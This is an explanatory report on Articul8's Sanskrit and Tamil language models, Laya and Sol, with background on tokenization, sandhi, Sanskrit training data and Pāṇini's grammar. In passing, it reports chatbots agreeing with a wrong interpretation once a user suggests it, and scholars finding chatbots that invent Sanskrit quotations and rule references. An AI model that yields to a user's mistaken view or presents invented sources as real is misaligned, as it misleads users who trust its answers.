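# Laya and Sol: Articul8's Sanskrit and Tamil language models

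## What are Laya and Sol, and who made them?

Laya and Sol are language models for Sanskrit and Tamil, respectively, made by Articul8, an American company whose main business is AI for industrial firms. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions, translate and write. Sanskrit is the classical language of Indian scholarship and of much Hindu, Buddhist and Jain literature, though few people speak it at home today. Tamil has a literature roughly two thousand years old and tens of millions of speakers, most of them in southern India and Sri Lanka.

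Hindustan Times' *With Laya, Sol, Articul8 puts language scholars at heart of heritage AI* (23 September 2026) describes Articul8 as exploring how linguistic rules and scholarly expertise could shape AI for Indian languages. The word "exploring" leaves some doubt about how finished Laya and Sol are. Articul8 uses the term "heritage model" for a model that specialises in a historical language and its texts. It sees a need for such models because it believes general-purpose models, which are built for all subjects and many languages, make errors in these languages that grammatical rules and scholars can correct. General-purpose models include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Arun Subramaniyan, Articul8's chief executive, complains that ChatGPT, Claude and others ended up agreeing with a wrong interpretation once someone suggested it to them.

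### From a funding plan to a launch in Chennai

In June 2026 The Economic Times reported that Articul8 was looking for investors in a new Indian company that would develop heritage models. Venture Intelligence's *Other Private Equity/Strategic Investments*, a digest of investment news, says the models would be trained on "traditional Indian knowledge systems", with Sanskrit as the main focus, and does not mention Tamil. In India that phrase usually covers the country's older learning in subjects such as philosophy, grammar, mathematics and medicine.

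The launch followed about three months later, on 15 September 2026, when Madras Sanskrit College and Articul8 presented a "Sanskrit Heritage Model and Platform" in Chennai, the capital of Tamil Nadu. The guest of honour was India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman. According to News Today's *Sanskrit-AI fusion opens gateway between ancient wisdom & future* (2026), she called the meeting of Sanskrit and modern technology a gateway between the wisdom of the past and the possibilities of the future. *AI to Bridge Sanskrit's Ancient Wisdom with Digital Generation* (Arul, 2026), in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes her description of Sanskrit as an "intellectual civilisation" that includes science and mathematics as well as literature and religion. The Tamil-language daily Dinamalar reported that she also wanted AI to make the work of Kālidāsa, the most celebrated classical Sanskrit poet, known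 to the world. These remarks express her hopes for the technology and are not evidence of how well the system reads Sanskrit.

Only three months passed between the search for funding and the public launch, so either Articul8 had done much of the work by June, before the new Indian company had its funding, or the system that Sitharaman launched was an early one. The dates are no reason to doubt that a working system exists, because adapting an existing model takes far less time than building one from scratch. Madras Sanskrit College already had its own AI project, which it calls Acharya-AI.

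According to Arul, who gives the most specific account of the platform, it works with the Sanskrit language and Sanskrit texts, lets users explore the knowledge in them, and lets users trace its responses back to their sources. Tracing matters most, because a student who asks what a text teaches about the duties of a king can check the passage behind the answer instead of taking it on trust. But a system can cite a genuine verse and still misconstrue it, and only a user who reads Sanskrit will notice. References also need to be precise. A reference to a whole epic is nearly useless, and even a reference to a single verse is useful only if the user knows which edition it comes from, since many Sanskrit works survive in differing versions. The sources found for this report don't describe the platform's collection of texts or how precise its references are.

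No source found establishes whether this platform is Laya, but the circumstantial case is fairly good. The company, the language and the "heritage" label are the same, and the launch and the Hindustan Times report were only eight days apart. The name of the system launched in Chennai also refers to both a model and a platform, so Laya could easily be the model, and the platform the application through which people use it. That is the most likely reading, but Articul8 may have more than one Sanskrit model, or may have given the name Laya to a later version. Present evidence therefore links source tracing only to the platform, and crediting Laya with it is an inference.

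Even less is documented about Sol. Hindustan Times is the only outlet found that names a Tamil model, and no launch date or partner institution for Sol has turned up. The Chennai launch was for the Sanskrit model, although the city is the capital of a Tamil-speaking state.

It is unclear why Articul8 chose the names Laya and Sol. *Laya* is a Sanskrit word with several senses, including musical tempo and dissolution, and *sol* is Tamil for "word". Both would make sense as names for a language model, but the company may have had something other than these dictionary meanings in mind.

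### Articul8

Articul8 began as a project inside the chipmaker Intel. Intel (2024) announced it as an independent company on 3 January 2024, jointly with DigitalBridge, an investment firm whose venture arm led the funding. The technology came from Intel, which also took a stake. By the time of the announcement, the consulting firm BCG had been working with the team for nearly two years and had deployed its software with several clients. Articul8 was selling to banks, aerospace companies, chipmakers and telecommunications firms. It promoted security as much as intelligence, telling customers that they could keep their data and train and run the model entirely within their own systems.

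Subramaniyan has led the company from the start. He was previously a vice president in Intel's division for data centres and AI, and NDTV reports that he had earlier worked in aerospace. In an interview, Pulse 2.0's *Articul8*, he said he wrote the business case for leaving Intel and raised the money himself. Some reports spell his name Subramaniam. Sources also differ on where the company is based. Articul8 (2026) datelined a January press release from Santa Clara, California, and a July announcement is datelined from nearby San Jose, while Venture Intelligence puts the headquarters in Dublin, California.

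Articul8 sells "domain-specific" models. *What is a domain-specific LLM?*, an explainer by Stryker for IBM, defines the term as a large language model trained or fine-tuned in one field so that it does that field's tasks better than a general-purpose model. Articul8's catalogue includes A8-Energy, A8-Semicon for semiconductors, A8-SupplyChain and A8-Fin for finance. A deal the company made two months before the Chennai launch makes Sanskrit seem a less odd addition to that list.

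ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, announced in July 2026 that it was developing a model of engineering standards with Articul8 (ASME, 2026). ASME publishes about 600 codes and standards, including rules for boilers and pressure vessels that engineers follow around the world. Articul8's software turns this library into a knowledge graph, a network of items and the links between them, which might link a clause about welds to the materials it covers. Engineers can ask the model questions or connect their own software directly to the graph. Subramaniyan argued that industrial work needs more precision, context and accountability than general-purpose systems can offer.

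As with Sanskrit, a learned institution brings expertise in an exacting body of texts, Articul8 brings the software, and the selling point is an answer that a specialist can check. Tracing answers to documents was already part of Articul8's business before it turned to Sanskrit. Subramaniyan told Pulse 2.0 that his favourite memory was of his team turning thousands of a customer's documents, spanning decades, into a knowledge base "with full traceability" in under 12 hours. The Sanskrit platform probably reuses some of this technology, though no source found confirms it.

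The parallel does not extend to authority. ASME can state what its current boiler code requires because it wrote the code, but nobody has that authority over a Sanskrit verse that commentators have disagreed about for centuries.

### How a language model works

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often fragments of words. The model then uses a sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, it picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation.

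The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and at each point compares its prediction with the token that really follows. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

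loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

In the Sanskrit sentence *rāmo vanaṃ gacchati* ("Rāma goes to the forest"), we can treat each word as one token for simplicity. If the model has seen *rāmo vanaṃ* and gives *gacchati* ("goes") a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). Training then adjusts the parameters to make *gacchati* more probable in that position. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments give the model a good deal of grammar and knowledge about the world, but the loss depends only on how probable the model finds the continuation in the training text, whether or not that text is grammatical or true.

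Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training on examples the developer has chosen, such as questions paired with approved answers. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Retrieval, by contrast, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in a stored collection and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model can then use those passages in its answer, and the system can show the user where they came from. This is the most common way to build a system with traceable answers. A model without retrieval can also produce references, but it generates them like any other text, so some may cite passages that do not exist.

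Articul8 combines these methods in its industrial models. *Articul8 AI bridges the industrial expertise gap with specialized Llama 4 models* (2026), an article by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, about its customer, describes the process. Articul8 starts with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Articul8 continues the pretraining on technical and scientific texts, then puts the model through repeated rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The resulting energy model scored 88 percent overall on Articul8's own energy benchmark. Because Articul8 created the benchmark, the score is only weak evidence of how the model would do on other people's questions, and it doesn't measure performance in Sanskrit.

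What Articul8 calls a model may also be several models. The company released its supply-chain models with ModelMesh, software that, according to VentureBeat, selects which AI model should handle which task. In the January deployment Articul8 announced for an unnamed chip company, its platform ran alongside Google's AI models.

"A Sanskrit model from Articul8" could describe several different things. Articul8 could have pretrained a new model on Sanskrit from the start, which would need a great deal of digital text. It could instead have taken an open-weight model and trained it further, as it did for energy, in which case Laya would normally inherit that model's tokenizer and whatever Sanskrit the original developer included. Or Laya could be mostly retrieval, with a general-purpose model writing the answers and largely determining how well Laya handles grammar. All three could accurately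 be called a "heritage model", but they would fail in different ways. An outsider would need to know the base model and the training method to tell them apart.

### What Articul8 has disclosed

In the table, "not found" means only that no statement on the point turned up. Articul8 may have made one.

| | Laya (Sanskrit) | Sol (Tamil) |
|---|---|---|
| Size (number of parameters) | Not found | Not found |
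| Base model | Not found | Not found |
| Training data | Not found for Laya by name; the June plan was for models trained on "traditional Indian knowledge systems" (Venture Intelligence) | Not found |
| Method | Linguistic rules and scholarly expertise, in general terms (Hindustan Times); technical details not found | The same general description; technical details not found |
| Test results | Not found | Not found |
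| Access | Terms not found; the Sanskrit platform launched on 15 September 2026 may or may not be Laya | Not found |
| Price | Not found | Not found |

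## Why do general-purpose models make mistakes in Sanskrit?

General-purpose models make two main kinds of mistakes in Sanskrit. They misread words, because Sanskrit writing doesn't clearly show where one word ends and the next begins, and because they have had little clean Sanskrit text to learn from. They also invent quotations and references, as they do in other languages, but far fewer people can spot a fake verse in Sanskrit than a fake quotation in English. The grammatical rules Articul8 proposes as a remedy could plausibly help with misread words, but they do little about invented quotations, which may be grammatically perfect.

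### Sandhi

Sanskrit spelling records sandhi, the sound changes that join neighbouring words or parts of words. *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of *tat* ("that") and *api* ("also"), which become *tadapi*. The space between the words disappears, and the final *t* that would have shown a reader where *tat* ended becomes *d*.

Indian philosophers discussed a sentence in which sandhi leaves two quite different readings open. *Śveto dhāvati* means either "the white one runs" or "the dog runs from here":

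- "The white one runs" starts as *śvetaḥ dhāvati*. The ending *-aḥ* becomes *-o* before a voiced consonant such as *dh*, which gives *śveto dhāvati*.
- "The dog runs from here" starts as *śvā itaḥ dhāvati*. The *ā* of *śvā* and the *i* of *itaḥ* merge into *e*, which gives *śvetaḥ dhāvati*. Then *-aḥ* becomes *-o* before *dh*, and the line is again *śveto dhāvati*.

Pāṇini's grammar has rules for joining words, and people who apply them to the same words nearly always get the same line. Splitting the line means applying the rules in reverse, which can give more than one answer. A reader can easily turn *śveto* back into *śvetaḥ*, but must then decide whether the *e* is original or came from two merged vowels. Iyer (1965), in *Vakyapadiya of Bhartrihari*, a translation of an ancient work on the philosophy of language, explains in a note that *śvetaḥ* can be one indivisible word or a combination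 of *śvā* and *itaḥ*. Nehrdich, Hellwig and Keutzer (2024), in *One Model is All You Need*, give the similar example of *mātāditiḥ*, which joins *mātā* ("mother") to the name of the goddess Aditi. The long *ā* where the words meet could have come from four different pairs of vowels.

Context usually makes the intended reading clear, but commentators have disagreed about some famous lines for centuries. Deshpande (2015), in *Examples of very ambiguous devanagari Sanskrit sentences*, cites one from the Bhagavad Gītā, *nāsato vidyate bhāvo nābhāvo vidyate sataḥ*. The philosopher Śaṅkara took it to mean that the unreal has no existence and the real has no non-existence. Other commentators read *bhāvo* ("existence") in the first clause as *abhāvo* ("non-existence"), so that neither the unreal nor the real has non-existence. Both readings are possible because an *a-* at the start of a word disappears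 after *-e*, so *vidyate bhāvo* and *vidyate abhāvo* sound the same.

A program that returns one split of this line gives one side's reading in a theological dispute, probably without mentioning the dispute. Lines like this also complicate Subramaniyan's complaint that chatbots agree with a wrong interpretation once someone suggests it. If a model accepts the other split when a user proposes it, the model may be too quick to agree, or it may be accepting a reading that respected commentators defended.

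### Compounds

Sanskrit writers also join words into compounds of any length. *Nīla* ("blue") and *utpala* ("lotus") make *nīlotpala*, in which *a* and *u* have merged into *o*. Normally only the last word in a compound has a case ending, so the endings that would show how the other words relate to it are missing. *Pitṛtarpaṇam* puts "ancestor" next to "satisfying", and the reader has to supply the "of". Even *nīlotpala* is ambiguous, because it can mean "blue lotus" or, as an adjective, describe a lake that has blue lotuses in it.

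English has the same problem on a small scale. An "ancient history teacher" may teach ancient history or may just be old. With three members there are two ways to group them, and the number then climbs quickly. For a compound of n + 1 members it is the Catalan number

C(n) = (2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!)

which comes to 14 for five members and 4,862 for ten. Dave, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Phonological Assimilation-Aware Neural Segmentation of Sanskrit Compounds*, built a small program to divide compounds into their members. When Dave and colleagues went through 300 of its errors by hand, 31 percent involved compounds nested more than four members deep. Finding the members is also only the start. A reader still has to work out how they group and what relation holds between them.

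### Inflection and word order

Sanskrit nouns have eight cases, whose endings mark roles that English marks by word order. Kumar (2026), in *Is Sanskrit the Most Token-Efficient Language?*, points out that *Rāmaḥ Rāvaṇaṃ hanti* ("Rāma kills Rāvaṇa") keeps its meaning in any order, because *-ḥ* marks the killer and *-ṃ* the victim. These endings make Sanskrit easier for a machine to interpret, at least in sentences like this one.

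Many Sanskrit endings can mark more than one grammatical role. Neuter nouns, for example, look the same as subject and as object. *Some Strategies to Capture Karaka-Yogyata with Special Reference to apadana* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with the sentence *yānaṃ vanaṃ gacchati*, which means "the vehicle goes to the forest", though its endings equally allow "the forest goes to the vehicle". A reader can rule out the second meaning only by knowing that forests don't move. Language models learn a great deal of such knowledge from ordinary text, so they may well handle this kind of ambiguity better than a program that has only grammar.

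Verse is harder, and a large part of Sanskrit literature is in verse. Poets arrange words to fit the metre, so an adjective can sit half a verse away from its noun. Teachers therefore rearrange a verse into prose order, the *anvaya*, before they explain it. To do this, a model has to split the words, work out which belong together and put them in order, and a mistake in splitting can cause errors in the later steps. Das, Jagadeeshan and colleagues (2025) tested this task in *Still Not There*, using verses from the two great epics. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did clearly worse than a much smaller model trained for Sanskrit.

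### What a tokenizer does to a Sanskrit line

Many tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes or characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until it has as many tokens as the developer wants, which can be 200,000 or more in recent models. It chooses pairs by frequency and doesn't use grammar, so common English words soon become single tokens, while Sanskrit words, which are rare in the sample, mostly stay in fragments.

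The tokenizer of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an extreme case. Before any merging it divides the text into runs of letters, and no token can cross those divisions. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) shows what this does to Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali and the usual one for printed Sanskrit. Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, classes Devanagari's vowel signs as marks rather than letters, so the tokenizer cuts a word at each of them. Applied to *śveto dhāvati*, श्वेतो धावति, the rule gives at least ten pieces:

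श / ् / व / े / त / ो / ध / ा / वत / ि

Only one of the nine cuts falls between words, at the written space. The reading about the dog has another word boundary, between *śvā* and *itaḥ*, but it lies inside the fourth piece, the sign for *e*. No tokenizer can cut there, because the end of one word and the beginning of the next have merged into a single character.

GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps vowel signs with their letters, which prevents the worst fragmentation, but it can't restore the word boundaries that sandhi hides or reconcile the different spellings that sandhi gives a single word. *Śvetaḥ* appears as *śveto* before *dh*, *śvetaś* before *c* and *śvetas* before *t*, and a model has to learn from examples that these are the same word. This scatters information about a word across its spellings. In *A Computational Approach to Measuring Semantic Change in Sanskrit Literature* (2026), undoing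 the sandhi in a historical collection raised the number of words that could be followed through all four of its periods from 801 to 1,345.

Sharma counted the tokens needed for 1,012 sentences that exist in Sanskrit, English and Hindi. GPT-2's tokenizer used 12.49 tokens for each written Sanskrit word, while the newer tokenizers from GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 3 used between 3.11 and 3.88. Tokens per word exaggerate the problem because sandhi and compounding fit more content into each written word. The Sanskrit sentences had 16,975 words and the English ones 21,901. For the same content, the three newer tokenizers needed 1.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens in Sanskrit as in English, but at most 1.35 times as many as in Hindi, so much of the increase over English also occurs in Hindi.

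Sanskrit's apparent compactness seems to come from its verse, or from the translations it is compared with, more than from the language itself. Some enthusiasts hold that this compactness would make Sanskrit an ideal language for AI with the right tokenizer, and Kumar's figures seem to support them. An average Gītā verse took 53.7 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer and only 21.7 with one trained on Sanskrit, about half of what its English translation took with a tokenizer trained on English. But metre encourages compression and translators spell things out, so comparing a verse with its translation is a poor way to compare the languages. Sharma trained matching Sanskrit and English tokenizers and compared them on modern prose. Sanskrit needed 3 to 14 percent more tokens than English at the two smaller vocabulary sizes. It needed slightly fewer only at the largest size, and only on the kind of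 prose the tokenizers had trained on.

Companies usually charge for AI by the token, and a model can take in only so many tokens at once. If a Sanskrit text needs twice as many tokens as its English translation, it costs about twice as much to process and half as much of it fits. It is less clear that the extra tokens make the answers worse. Sharma draws no conclusion about accuracy, and the best evidence against a simple link is Nehrdich and colleagues' ByT5-Sanskrit. This model reads single bytes instead of using a conventional tokenizer, so its sequences are much longer than those the three newer tokenizers produce, yet it is among the best programs for splitting Sanskrit. Long sequences alone therefore can't explain the mistakes. Badly placed token boundaries may cause some of them, and too little training text probably causes more.

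If Articul8 built Laya from Llama 4, as it did its energy model, Laya probably has one of the tokenizers Sharma measured. Switching to a tokenizer made for Indian languages might not have helped, because the three that Sharma tested also used many more tokens for Sanskrit than for English. A tokenizer designed around word structure might do better. *BHARATI* (2026) reports 1.62 tokens per Sanskrit word for such a tokenizer, compared with 9.13 for GPT-2's on the same sentences, though a low count doesn't prove that the tokens are meaningful.

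### How much Sanskrit there is to learn from

In *Sanskrit Travelogue*, De Luca, Croce and Basili (2026) merged eight digital libraries into what they believe is the largest open, annotated collection of Sanskrit, with 12,394 texts and 73.1 million tokens. General-purpose models train on trillions of tokens. Even if a language model split each of the collection's tokens into four, the collection would make up about 0.03 percent of one trillion tokens.

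Scanned books add much more text, but it contains errors. ByT5-Sanskrit was trained on about 5.4 billion characters. About 95 percent of them came from a collection made up mostly of Internet Archive scans that optical character recognition (OCR) software had converted to text. Another 254 million came from a library of manually typed texts. Scholars had checked the word division and grammar in about 35 million characters, less than 1 percent of the total.

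OCR errors matter because a model learns from misprints in its pretraining text just as it learns from real words. *Gacchati* means "he goes", and *gacchanti*, "they go", often differs from it in Devanagari by a single dot. If the OCR software misses the dot, the text has a singular verb with a plural subject, and training makes the model slightly more likely to produce that combination. Software can correct OCR output, but a corrector trained on one OCR program's errors may not work on another's. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) trained a corrector on the mistakes one OCR program made in Hindi. The corrector improved that program's output, but it either made no difference to other programs' output or made it worse.

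A large amount of imperfect text can evidently teach a model the common patterns of a language. Nehrdich and colleagues chose the noisy scans deliberately, because earlier work on Latin had done well with similar material, and their model set new records on several tasks. Scanning errors probably do more harm to rare words and exact quotations, which a model may have seen only once or twice.

Some Sanskrit literature also exists only in manuscripts that nobody has photographed or transcribed. No reliable count of these manuscripts was found, so the share of the literature missing from training data is unknown.

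Developers can generate text instead. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (October 2026) released 2.6 trillion tokens in the native scripts of India's 22 constitutionally listed languages, including Sanskrit. Every document is a machine translation from English. This text could greatly improve a model's fluency in modern Sanskrit prose, but it adds no classical verse or commentary, and a model trained on it can learn the translation program's grammatical mistakes. Human translations are much scarcer. *Samasāmayik* (2026), a collection of matched Hindi and Sanskrit sentences, has about 92,000 pairs.

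### How well programs can find the words

Researchers have worked for more than twenty years on segmentation, which means splitting a joined line into separate words. Goyal and Huet (2016) called it the main difficulty in analysing Sanskrit by computer and wrote that no program could yet do the whole analysis reliably without human help.

Huet's system, Sanskrit Heritage, works from a dictionary. It generates the inflected forms of the dictionary's words, then moves through a line, undoing possible sandhi changes and keeping the splits in which every piece is one of those forms. Its great strength is showing users every split the grammar allows, including both readings of *śveto dhāvati*. It handles words missing from the dictionary poorly, and it needs another way to choose among the splits it finds.

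ByT5-Sanskrit instead learns from examples to rewrite a joined line with its words separated. On three standard tests, it split 90.1, 93.8 and 94.3 percent of sentences without error. De Luca and colleagues report a lower figure, 84.6 percent, on their own collection. These are good results for such an ambiguous task, but a program that split 90 percent of the Gītā's 700 verses correctly would still make at least one mistake in each of the other 70.

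A model gets much of its information about a word from the words around it. When Dave and colleagues gave ByT5-Sanskrit compounds with no sentence around them, it divided only 73 percent correctly. Their own program, which has roughly a thousandth as many parameters but was trained on isolated words, divided 81 percent correctly. General-purpose models can learn this task too. In *The Gemma Sutras*, Samarth P and Mahalingam (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 for it.

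*A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthānatrayī with Śaṅkara's Bhāṣya* (Maharaj, July 2026) combines nearly all of these methods. It presents an edition of the core texts of Vedānta philosophy (ten Upaniṣads, the Brahmasūtra and the Gītā) with Śaṅkara's commentaries. A reader can click on any word to see how it splits, its grammar and its meaning. The software first looks for an existing split in an annotated collection, then consults a list of 927,000 inflected forms from Sanskrit Heritage, and applies sandhi rules if both fail. Anthropic's Claude Opus, a general-purpose model, analyses what remains, as well as every word of the root texts in context. For the root texts, a second pass then tries to refute the first. A mechanical check confirms that the proposed pieces join to form the written text.

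That last check takes little compute and catches impossible splits. It can't show which of two possible splits is correct, since both *śvetaḥ dhāvati* and *śvā itaḥ dhāvati* would pass.

For the commentaries, the software's grammatical analysis agreed with Sanskrit Heritage in 98.8 percent of the cases that could be compared. But the Heritage list included only about 27 percent of the eligible nouns and adjectives, and the missing ones include many of the harder forms. Some of the agreement may also be circular, because the software consults Heritage data itself, although Maharaj describes the list as independent of the analyses. The software's splits exactly matched those in a separate annotated collection in 73.7 percent of 1,811 cases, and many of the rest partially overlapped. So the software did much better on grammar than on segmentation, at least in the cases that could be checked.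 It sends the 1,687 forms it marked as least certain to a human Sanskritist, whose corrections override its own analyses in every later version.

### What Sanskritists found when they used chatbots

Most people who ask a chatbot about Sanskrit do so without such checks. In September 2025, members of INDOLOGY, a mailing list for scholars of classical India, compared their experiences with chatbots. Dezső (2025), in *AI hallucinations*, used ChatGPT for research and found its general answers promising and often intriguing. When he asked for precise references, however, most of what it gave him was invented, including Sanskrit quotations that did not exist. ChatGPT also failed to notice that he had accidentally named the wrong author in his question. Claude pointed out the mistake but also made things up.

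Deshpande (2025), in the same discussion, wrote that ChatGPT and other chatbots had several times answered his questions about Pāṇini with irrelevant rules under the wrong numbers. Scholars cite Pāṇini's rules by book, chapter and position. For example, 6.1.77 is the rule by which *iti* and *ādi* become *ityādi*. A rule's wording doesn't indicate its number, so a model without retrieval can get the number right only if it saw the two together often enough in training. Sandhi does not cause this problem, and looking the rule up in a stored copy of the grammar would fix it far more reliably than any amount of training in how to apply the rule.

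In *AI hallucinations*, Taber (2025) also quotes, below his own post, other contributors who had different kinds of trouble. Lyne Bansat-Boudon found an AI-generated summary that translated *Dhvanyāloka*, the title of a famous treatise on poetics, as "world of implied meanings" or "light of suggestion". The title joins *dhvani* ("suggestion") to *āloka* ("light"). The summary left out the mark on the long *ā*, which makes the ending look like *loka* ("world") and probably led to the mistake. A rule-based splitter working from the correct spelling could have helped here.

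Antonia Ruppel was more positive. She used the Chinese model DeepSeek to draft vocabulary lists for Sanskrit texts, estimated that they were 75 to 80 percent correct, and spent considerable time fixing the rest. She advised using AI for tedious tasks when checking the result is easier than doing the work. Taber still found the models inadequate for difficult philosophical texts, because a translator must at some point understand what the author is talking about.

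These are a few reports from experts, and most don't include the exact questions or the model versions. Experts are also more likely to report a failure than a routine success. The reports are good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 could not be trusted for references, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They are more than a year old, and the technology changes quickly.

I found no record of anyone putting Dezső's or Deshpande's questions to a newer model. The closest evidence is Maharaj's edition, for which Claude, a general-purpose model, produced word-by-word analyses that were mostly correct, with other software and a human reviewer to catch its mistakes. This is some reason to expect newer chatbots to parse Sanskrit better than the INDOLOGY posts suggest. It is little evidence of whether they still invent verses, because Claude was given the text and never had to quote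 from memory.

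## How can Pāṇini's grammar be built into a language model?

Developers can use Pāṇini's grammar to split text into tokens, generate training examples, score a model's answers during training, or check its output. They can also keep the grammar in a separate program that the model can query. All of these methods need the grammar as working software. Much of that software already exists, but there is far less evidence that it makes a large language model better at Sanskrit. The rules should help most with rare word forms, but they can't determine what a sentence means.

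Articul8's choice among these methods is unknown. Pāṇini is the natural source for the linguistic rules that Hindustan Times mentions, but the features that Arul gives for the Chennai platform, such as source tracing, don't require grammar rules. Even if Articul8 said that the rules were part of Laya's "architecture", the method would still be largely unclear. Engineers normally use that word for the structure of the network that makes the predictions, which none of these methods has to change. Companies also use it loosely for a whole system, including any programs attached to the model.

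### How the Aṣṭādhyāyī works

Pāṇini composed the Aṣṭādhyāyī ("eight chapters") around 500 BCE, though some scholars date him a century or more later. It is a procedure for building correct words and sentences from roots and affixes. Its rules are extremely short, and understanding one usually requires knowing several others.

Bhavana's *Computing Processes and Pāṇini’s Aṣṭādhyāyī* describes three lists that Pāṇini's rules use. The first arranges sounds in 14 short strings so that a single syllable can stand for a class of sounds. The second records how each of about 2,000 verb roots behaves, and the third groups nouns that follow the same special rules.

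The earlier example of *iti* and *ādi* joining as *ityādi* shows how much Pāṇini packs into a rule. Rule 6.1.77 has three words, *iko yaṇ aci*. *Ik* stands for the vowels *i*, *u*, *ṛ* and *ḷ*, *yaṇ* for the consonants *y*, *v*, *r* and *l*, and *ac* for all vowels. The case endings show what each class does: the genitive marks what goes out, the nominative what comes in, and the locative what has to follow. So the rule means "in place of *ik*, *yaṇ*, before a vowel". In the notation Bhavana uses, where the brackets hold the change and everything outside them is context, the example is

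it[i → y]ādi

In *Computational Linguistics for Sanskrit and Modern Indian Languages*, Koranne sums up the general pattern of Pāṇini's rules as "X becomes Y in the environment Z". A rule often omits part of this pattern, which readers have to carry over from an earlier rule. For example, rule 6.1.78 gives only the change from *e*, *o*, *ai* and *au* to *ay*, *av*, *āy* and *āv*, and the condition "before a vowel" comes from 6.1.77. A retrieval system that looked up only the text of 6.1.78 would therefore give the model a rule without its condition, so the system would also need a commentary or an expanded translation.

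Rules like these replace sounds, and others add affixes, insert extra sounds or form compounds. Pāṇini's grammar also has rules that don't change words. Some define technical terms. Some are headings that apply to the rules below them, in a few cases to more than a thousand. Metarules govern how the other rules apply, and they have caused programmers the most trouble.

### From *bhū* to *bhavati*

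The verb *bhavati* ("is" or "becomes") is the third person singular present of the root *bhū*. Vidyut, a free library of Sanskrit software, derives it in 20 steps, which the table groups into ten.

| Rules | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3.1 | *Bhū* counts as a verb root | bhū |
| 3.2.123 | Present time calls for the placeholder ending *laṭ* | bhū + laṭ |
| 1.3.2, 1.3.3, 1.3.9 | The markers *a* and *ṭ* drop out | bhū + l |
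| 1.3.78, 3.4.78 | The active third person singular ending *tip* replaces the placeholder | bhū + tip |
| 1.3.3, 1.3.9 | The marker *p* drops out | bhū + ti |
| 3.4.113, 3.1.68 | *Ti* belongs to a class of endings that calls for the suffix *śap* after the root | bhū + śap + ti |
| 1.3.3, 1.3.8, 1.3.9 | The markers *ś* and *p* drop out | bhū + a + ti |
| 3.4.113, 1.4.13, 7.3.84 | *A* belongs to the same class as *ti*, *bhū* is now a stem, and its *ū* strengthens to *o* | bho + a + ti |
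| 1.4.14, 6.1.78 | The whole counts as a word, and *o* becomes *av* before a vowel | bhav + a + ti |
| 8.4.68 | The last rule of the grammar adjusts the sound of short *a*, with no effect on spelling | bhavati |

The letters that drop out are instructions to other rules. The *p* of *śap* allows the vowel before it to strengthen. The root *tud* ("strike") takes the suffix *śa*, which has no *p*. Both suffixes end up as a plain *a*, but *tud* keeps its vowel and gives *tudati*, where *śap* would have given *todati*. Ordinary text contains *bhavati* and *tudati* but not the markers, so a language model trained on it has to learn from examples that the two roots belong to different classes.

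The same rules turn *nī* ("lead") into *nayati* by strengthening *ī* to *e*, then changing *e* to *ay* before a vowel. Given a root's class, a program can produce forms that appear nowhere in the training data, which is the main attraction of rules for a language with little text.

### When two rules apply at once

The table leaves out a choice between two rules at *bhū + a + ti*. Rule 7.3.84 changes *ū* to *o*, but rule 6.4.77 would change it to *uv* and produce the wrong form, *bhuvati*. Pāṇini's metarule for such conflicts is 1.4.2, *vipratiṣedhe paraṃ kāryam*, which means roughly "in a conflict, do the *para* one". *Para* can mean "later" or "following". Traditional grammarians take it to mean the rule that comes later in the grammar, provided that the two are of equal strength. Since 7.3.84 comes after 6.4.77, this reading gives the correct form, *bhavati*.

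Choosing the later rule gives the wrong classical Sanskrit form for *mantraiḥ* ("by the mantras"), which starts as *mantra + bhis*. Rule 7.1.9 replaces *bhis* with *ais*, which leads to the correct form, *mantraiḥ*. The later rule, 7.3.103, changes the final *a* of *mantra* to *e*, which leads to *mantrebhiḥ*. Grammarians knew the right form and developed further principles to reach it. A well-known maxim, quoted in *A fast prakriyā generator* (Prasad, 2024), ranks a later rule above an earlier one, but ranks three other kinds of rule higher still, with exceptions to general rules at the top.

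Rishi Rajpopat proposed a simpler answer in his doctoral thesis at Cambridge. He took *para* to mean the right-hand side of the word being built. When one rule applies to the left part and another to the right part, the rule for the right part is used. In *mantra + bhis*, that rule changes *bhis*, giving *mantraiḥ*. The University of Cambridge's *Solving grammar's greatest puzzle* (2022) reports that this reading produces correct words with almost no exceptions and makes hundreds of later metarules unnecessary. Rajpopat's supervisor, Vincenzo Vergiani, thought it would revolutionise the study of Sanskrit.

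The university was publicising its own student's work, and its article quotes no critics. A defender of the traditional reading could point out that the article's other example, *guruṇā* ("by the guru"), fits both readings of *para*. The word comes from *guru + ā*. Rule 7.3.120 replaces *ā* with *nā*, and the competing rule is presumably 6.1.77, which would change *u* to *v*. Rule 7.3.120 applies on the right and also comes later in the grammar, so both readings select it. The conflict in *bhavati* is a bigger problem for Rajpopat. Both rules there change the root, on the left, so he needs some principle other than a preference for the right to choose between them. These points don't refute him, but more than these examples would be needed to show that 1.4.2 alone is enough to make the whole grammar work.

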